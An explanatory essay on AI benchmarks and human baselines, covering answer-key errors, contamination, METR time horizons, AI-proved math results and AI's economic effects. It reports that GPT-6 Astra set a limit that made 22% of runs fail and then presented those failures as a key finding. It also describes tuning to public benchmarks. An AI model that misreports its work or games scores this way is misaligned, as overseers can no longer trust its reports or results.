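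The test errors had made AI look worse than it was. That is to be expected when the best systems are very good, because a wrong answer key mostly lowers the scores of test-takers who know the right answer. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before an earlier team revised the questions and second from the top afterward. A faulty key can favor either people or AI, and it matters most when their scores are close.

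### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It usually raises only the model's score, because the people whose scores set the baseline haven't normally seen the test. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the questions without having seen them, and has memorized the answers to a random 20%. It will score 76% (all of the memorized 20%, plus 70% of the rest) and beat a human baseline of 75% that it would otherwise have missed.

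The effect can be far larger. Declerck and colleagues cite an analysis of WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, in which a language model called BART correctly answered 76% of the questions that overlapped with its training set. It answered less than 2% correctly when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. The 76% score alone would not have revealed this problem. BART is an old and weak model, and today's systems would not necessarily fail in the same way.

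Benchmarks made from public material are especially prone to contamination, because models may have been trained on that material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called that test of software repair "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models' pass rate on the newer test's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The increase could reflect real progress, contamination or both, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

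Keeping the questions private helps a great deal. According to systems-analysis.ru, FrontierMath's main scores come from private problems. Using new questions, as the Olympiad does, also helps. Neither measure is perfect, since developers can still tune their systems to the style of a hidden test by submitting many versions and keeping the best.

### The bar exam and the practice of law

Even if a test is new, its answer key has no errors, and the model doesn't cheat, the model can pass and still lack the ability people associate with the test. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

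In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Burden accepts the result but argues that it doesn't show GPT-4 could practice law at the level of a human lawyer. The exam works for people because those who pass it usually have other abilities that it doesn't test directly. A law graduate who can analyze a contract dispute on paper can normally also check that a case exists before citing it. One lawyer who used ChatGPT to find earlier decisions was fined because the chatbot had invented some of them.

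The argument doesn't depend on the case of the fined lawyer, which is an anecdote about an early chatbot, and human lawyers make serious mistakes too. Exam scores are linked to professional skill in people, but someone has to establish that link again for AI. Burden gives an older example from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern puzzle common in intelligence tests. By 1990, computer programs could beat most people on it but could do little else.

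A score on a low-validity test is poor evidence of either skill or lack of skill, so a model might be better at legal work than its exam score suggests. A study could settle the matter by testing the exam's predictive validity, meaning whether AI systems with higher bar exam scores also do better legal work on real cases. Burden doesn't offer such a study for GPT-4, so the claim that the exam lacks validity for AI is a plausible argument rather than a measured result.

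Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports that researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities reviewed more than 440 benchmarks and found that almost all had weaknesses that "undermine the validity of the resulting claims". These weaknesses can range from a vague definition to a fatal flaw, so some scores may still be useful. But anyone who claims that an AI can do a lawyer's job because it passed the law exam should have to provide evidence that the one follows from the other.

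### Results that need no human answer key

Some tasks can be scored without relying on annotators' opinions. Games are the clearest case. The rules of chess, not an answer key, determined that IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Games can also support a much stronger claim than most benchmarks, because a system that keeps beating the champion is better than any individual, not just the average player.

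Even then, the claim needs some care. Burden asks how to describe a chess program that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. A program can have a weakness that strong players never think to exploit, and only a wide range of opponents will reveal it.

Executable tests do a similar job for software. A model writes code, and a computer runs it to check whether the new feature works and the old ones still do. No one has to judge the code by eye, and it can differ completely from a human programmer's. But people write the tests, which can miss bugs or reject a correct solution that works in an unexpected way. OpenAI looked for such flaws when it audited SWE-bench Pro. Passing is strong evidence that the code does what the tests check, but weaker evidence that a maintainer would want it.

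Mathematics allows the strictest check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The program doesn't need a reference proof, so it can check an argument that no human has found. Researchers can therefore test AI on questions without a known answer. According to systems-analysis.ru, FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved research questions, with solutions checked by specialist mathematicians and purpose-built programs.

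A system that correctly solves a problem mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve is ahead of the whole field on that problem, which is the strongest of the four senses of "superhuman". This doesn't show that the system is better at mathematics in general, since it may have failed on many other problems that nobody announced. The proof assistant only checks the proof against the formal statement it receives, so a person still has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem.

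## Which human baselines AI has passed, and how fast

By December 2026, AI systems had passed the human score on several of the best-known benchmarks and had gone from almost zero to nearly full marks on others. The table gives two scores for each of eight benchmarks, one from launch or soon after and one more recent. The last column shows the number of months between those scores, not how long AI took to catch up with people.

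| Benchmark | Human reference | Early score | Recent score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 94.9%, one practiced annotator | 71.8% (September 2010) | 99.0% (November 2021) | 134 |
| SuperGLUE (English-language tasks) | 89.8, mostly crowdworkers | about 71 (May 2019) | 91.3 (October 2022) | 41 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 69.7% or 81.2%, PhD-level experts | 39% (November 2023) | 95.45% (September 2026) | 34 |
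| OSWorld (computer tasks) | about 72%, computer science students | about 12% (April 2024) | 66.3% (reported April 2026) | 24 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions) | no single group | under 10% (January 2025) | about 30 points higher a year later | 12 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | no single group | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | at least two people solved each puzzle | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 |
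| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | people can solve every environment | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% standard setup, 100% adapted setup (November 2026) | 8 |

Developers have mostly stopped reporting results on ImageNet and SuperGLUE, so the recent scores in those two rows are years old.

QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier AI. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The score is 93 points higher than the early one, but the early score comes from the original problems and the recent one from the corrected version, so better answer keys account for some of the gain. The audit found errors in only 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so unless Tier 4 had a much higher error rate than the other tiers, the corrections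 explain less than half of the gain.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 79% on the standard setup. Another Mowshowitz post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the test's makers on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. People are still ahead on the standard setup, but the 100% is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules when it has the right supporting software.

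The OSWorld comparison is harder to update because developers have moved to a new version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to about 40. The new version has different tasks, so Astra's score doesn't show that it has caught up with students, even though it matches their score on the original OSWorld.

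Humanity's Last Exam has no ordinary human baseline because specialists wrote the questions, each in their own field, and nobody is a specialist in all of them. Stanford HAI describes it as built to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts, but AI scores still rose 30 points in a single year.

### Whether baselines fall faster than before

The time from a benchmark's launch to the first score above the human reference has shrunk. ImageNet's organizers held their first contest in 2010, and in February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94%, just under the annotator's 5.1%. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, 20 months after the benchmark's launch. AI systems passed the human reference on GPQA Diamond after 10 or 13 months, depending on which expert figure one uses, and on ARC-AGI-3 after eight months, if the adapted setup counts.

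The intervals would shrink even if AI improved at a constant rate, so they don't by themselves show that progress is accelerating. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year on a fixed scale of ability. If a team builds a test on which people lead the best system by 50 points, AI catches up in five years. Much later, AI has matched people on nearly all tasks, and the largest lead another team can find is 10 points, which AI closes in one year. New tests have to be just beyond what current models can do, and as AI gets closer to human performance, people's lead on those tests gets smaller.

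The way authors choose questions adds to this. Humanity's Last Exam dropped candidate questions that existing models answered correctly, which guaranteed a low score at launch. Those models missed some of the remaining questions by chance, and the next model won't miss all the same ones.

A fairer test tracks many models on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (both explained below), an index of mathematics scores, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The paper fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checks how well each predicts later scores.

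Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted the data for those three best, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. The WeirdML data from before reasoning models also cover only about a year, so a modest change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

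There is good evidence for acceleration, but mainly for a single change of pace, which is a weaker claim than the "ever faster" in premise 2. The data can't rule out the stronger claim, because curves that keep steepening fitted some of the measures nearly as well. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale.

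### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete rather than giving it a percentage score. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time. One way to write the curve is

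*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

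The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day of a job. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to rather less than two hours of an experienced employee's time.

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5's release in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that autumn. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026. But Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and models were solving most of those it had. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates had also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. A correction in March lowered recent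 models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, 2026).

METR added longer tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the update, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, so the work-week figure is much less certain than GPT-5's two hours, which was based largely on timed human attempts.

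METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. At that rate the horizon more than triples in a year, while at 3.6 months per doubling it grows tenfold. As a rough check, going from 2.3 hours for GPT-5 to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra takes about four doublings, and Astra was in use about 13 months after GPT-5 came out. That is a little over three months per doubling, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

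The growth rate of METR's time horizons appears more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR leaves out people who failed a task when it averages human completion times, and it treats the resulting times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include the missing uncertainty. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the growth rate as well, but this bias remains untested.

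Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in the chart less impressive than it looks. The recent growth is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-5's horizon was already well past 30 minutes and horizons have since doubled at least as fast on harder tasks.

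### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's mathematics index, which it built to be comparable, shows how this kind of scale works. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

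A computer finds the values that best match all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale if other models' results link their tests. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones are used to distinguish the best models.

Epoch AI's mathematics index has no human baseline, so a model's score doesn't show whether the model is better than people at anything. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to match its main index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, somewhat more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

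According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so the record rose more than 11 points in five months, about twice the usual rate. Epoch AI changed its scoring method during that period, but this moved the scores of most recent models by only about a point. Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that the new record is just one data point.

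The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder with 169, has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A lead of a few points on the index may therefore not mean that a model is more capable.

### Problems that no person had solved

In late 2026, AI helped settle several questions for which the human baseline was the combined work of all mathematicians. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November, 167 years after it was posed. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

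On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Many operations on a space map some smaller part of it into itself, as spinning a globe leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every operation of a certain well-behaved kind, on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, must do this. The paper proves that the answer is no by building an operation that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

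OpenAI released several results in the same weeks. One of its models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers had expected the final answer to be 2. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. On December 4, OpenAI also released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question in topology.

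Five or six such results have appeared in fields as far apart as number theory and optimization, so it is hard to attribute them all to a lucky fit between a problem and a model. They include both proofs and counterexamples, so the models weren't repeating a single method.

Physics has similar cases, though the sourcing is weaker. Mowshowitz writes that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Linford's newsletter *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day.

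Several of these results came from models that the public can't use. Scores for released models, including those in the table, probably understate what the leading companies' internal models can do.

### Comparisons with experts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute tests models in areas where ability could be dangerous, using questions it keeps private. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024 and later beat them by about 60%, which means a score of about 61% if that margin is relative to the experts' 38%. Models also gave better advice than experts on experiments that had gone wrong.

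In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice, and by late 2025 they completed about half. During 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish was doubling at least every eight months or so.

Those figures are now out of date. In December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had never done so. The conditions favored the attacker because the models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real company with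 an alert security team would be a harder target, but the simulated network had no deliberately planted way in.

### Where AI still trails people

AI excels at some very hard tasks and fails at others that most people find easy, a pattern sometimes called the jagged frontier. Reading a clock is the standard example. Stanford HAI reports that the best model read clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The model's figure may well be out of date, because the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 15 points since March 2026, when it was about 159.

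Robots are further behind. Stanford HAI reports that they succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a set of object-handling tasks in simulation, but at only 12% of "real household tasks". It attributes the difference to homes being less predictable than labs. But the 12% probably comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, the household benchmark in the same chapter, which also runs in simulation. If so, the gap has more to do with the length and complexity of chores, and robots might do even worse in real homes.

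Driving is the exception in the physical world. Waymo was providing about 450,000 driverless trips a week in five American cities, and Apollo Go completed 11 million in China during 2025. But both companies operate mostly where the weather is good, and people stand by remotely to take over.

AI also trails people on work that calls for judgment. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests for AI. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing tests, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". That bar is presumably somewhat lower than the standard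 for a design METR's staff would actually use.

A common explanation for the jagged frontier is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. This fits the gains in mathematics and code, and the weakness in judgment. It doesn't fit the weakness in reading clocks, because a computer can easily check whether a model read the time correctly. Developers have probably neglected clock reading, and one who cared about it could probably close the gap with enough training pictures. Judgment is harder to train because someone has to decide what a good answer is each time, and people often disagree. There is not yet an equivalent of the 3.6-month doubling time for judgment. METR has only a few tasks of this kind so far, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

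## What passing a baseline means for real work

A model that passes a human baseline has no effect on a hospital or a software company until somebody there uses it, and even then the effect may be smaller than people would expect from its score. The United Nations panel describes a four-step path from technology to economic outcomes, and each step can be slow for its own reasons.

| Step | What can delay it |
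|---|---|
| From technology to access | No internet connection (a quarter of the world's population is offline), or a developer that withholds a model it considers dangerous |
| From access to adoption | High upfront costs, uncertain returns, no obvious use, untrained or unwilling staff |
| From adoption to diffusion | Firms and countries with less money, data and skill than the early adopters |
| From diffusion to economic outcomes | Work that people have to reorganize before the tool pays off |

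The last step can take the longest. Factories had electricity decades before their productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Firms first spend money on data, training and new procedures, and output rises later. Weak economic figures today are therefore compatible with either large or small effects in ten years.

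### From benchmark tasks to acceptable work

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects exists before any organization is involved, because benchmark tasks are usually tidier than jobs. OpenAI designed GDPval to avoid this by using realistic tasks from 44 occupations in nine major sectors. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, while AI's economic effects stayed muted.

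One possible reason is that developers have learned to do well on the public tasks. Mercor, a company that sells tests and training data to AI developers, compares scores on the original benchmark with scores on its own extended version:

| Model | Original GDPval | Extended version | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
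| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Of the five models, the one that came last on the original tasks came first on the extended version and lost about half as much as the others. That looks like tuning to the public tasks, because one would expect the models to lose similar amounts if the new tasks were just harder. However, Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests become less useful over time. OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval result for its newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to an October article in EconoTimes (2026).

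Fable 5 does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 each on average. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index launched about eight months earlier. Some of the gain came from better supporting software rather than the models themselves, but a sixfold rise in eight months is very fast.

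The coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them, a stricter standard than passing automated tests. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 49.1% for the model, the highest in the company's comparison.

Epoch AI tested this most directly by giving models its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards they apply to employees in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but the ones they missed were often the ones that mattered. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A manager would have rejected the work or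 sent it back on every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in November either.

The Epoch score has a built-in bias against AI. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once AI can do them, the average can stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the work.

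### What happened when programmers adopted AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

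The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but AI doesn't account for all of the increase. The analysis compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with colleagues' output in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% came when a developer first picked up a tool, and the rest built up with use.

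Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods give average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time, which is plausible but hard to prove without random assignment.

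The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the changes got larger, so people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Developers only reverse a change when someone notices a problem, so a flat reversal rate is less reassuring when people look less closely.

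The company was also an unusually favorable place for AI. It put no limit on spending, and the average monthly bill for its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank or tax office that depends on decades-old software should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

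Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to track the gains beyond that stage. It matches each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

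| Measure | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Code went up seventeenfold and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a production model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. What matters is how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here only for illustration), one stage works like this:

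*Y* = (½ × *X*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

*Y* is the stage's output, *X* is the code that arrives and *H* is the human effort available to review and finish it, all starting at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort then limits output. Doubling both the code and the human effort would double output.

The change for users was even smaller. New app releases increased in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, which can be useful without finding a public audience.

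Both studies are observational. The best randomized evidence is older. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies with 4,867 developers and found that access to AI autocomplete raised completed tasks by 26%, give or take about 20 points. This is evidence of a real gain from even the weakest generation of tools, but we can learn little from it about agents. The human bottleneck may also ease as AI takes over reviewing, which has already begun at He and colleagues' company.

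### Clinics and classrooms

In medicine, the clearest gains are in paperwork. Lynch reports that doctors in several hospital systems spent up to 83% less time writing notes when AI drafted them from the patient's visit. The evidence on diagnosis and treatment is much weaker. A review of more than 500 clinical AI studies found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

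An exam question presents the relevant facts and has one right answer, while a real patient may leave out an important symptom. The 5% figure means that most studies couldn't have detected a failure of clinical AI, not that clinical AI fails. The United Nations panel cites some encouraging results from practice, in Kenyan studies where AI support for clinical staff improved outcomes.

A school experiment shows that AI can raise students' practice scores and still harm their learning. In Türkiye, researchers randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary school students to practice mathematics with or without AI. According to the panel, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, and students with a tutor that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practiced without AI. The tutor that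 gave hints reduced this harm.

### Radiology

Radiology is the best-known example of a failed prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could.

Hinton had a point about accuracy. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated the risk first, and only high-risk scans got a second reader. In results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms did not rise significantly.

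Yet demand for radiologists grew. Mousa (2025), in *Works in Progress*, reports that American training programs in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Part of the reason is that radiologists do more than read scans, which took up about 36% of their time in one Canadian study. The rest went to tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Most approved software also looked for one or a few conditions at a time, and could do worse at a hospital whose machines or patients differed from those in its training data. Rules and insurance terms often required a doctor's signature anyway. Doctors also tend to order more scans when scans become quicker to read.

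Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that his prediction had been too broad and wrong on timing, but right about the direction. He could still be right about the direction, but better AI removes only some of the obstacles. A single system that reliably reads every type of scan would solve the problem of the old software being too narrow, but it wouldn't change who is legally responsible for a missed tumor.

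### Employment and growth

In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. In Denmark, researchers found that AI had almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The United Nations panel concludes from these contrasting findings that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

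The panel's explanation may be true, but these studies are weak evidence for it because they measure different things. The American study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used payroll records to follow young workers in exposed occupations. The Danish study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), compared people of all ages who used chatbots with people who didn't, and its first results ran only to 2024. Lynch reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown. The average change across all ages could therefore be near zero in the United States too. A fair test would compare young Danes with young Americans in the same jobs and years.

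It is also hard to tell how much of the American decline AI caused. The panel warns of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Payroll data don't depend on what companies say, but other changes could have affected the same occupations at the same time.

AI has already added to economic growth, mostly through company spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Building a data center adds to GDP even if it is never put to good use, so these figures are almost no evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

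Forecasts of AI's economic effect over the next decade range from a total productivity gain of less than 1% to 5–7% more GDP, with some scenarios far above that. In one large survey that the panel cites, experts disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI progress. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of progress.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and the replies

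In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton University, argue that society will absorb AI slowly enough to have time to adapt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Their argument depends on distinguishing the invention of methods from product development, adoption and diffusion, because only invention moves at the speed of AI research. Safety concerns rightly slow adoption in high-stakes fields such as medicine. Elsewhere, people have to learn the tools and organizations have to change their procedures, which faster computers can't do for them. Hospitals also can't experiment on patients as quickly or as often as developers can run simulated trials.

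If that is right, benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI's effects arrive gradually, leaving institutions time to respond, though they are often slow to do so.

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. They also pointed out that few people used the best AI they had access to. Before GPT-5 came out, less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2025 they wrote a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Both sides agreed that such AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon and companies deployed it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether such systems will arrive soon, as well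 as how fast organizations change.

Lynch reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure is almost certainly not worldwide, because Lynch also ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%, and a global average of 53% is almost impossible if only 23 countries are above 28.3%. It may come from a survey in a single country. The United Nations panel's count of more than a billion weekly users equals about one person in eight worldwide.

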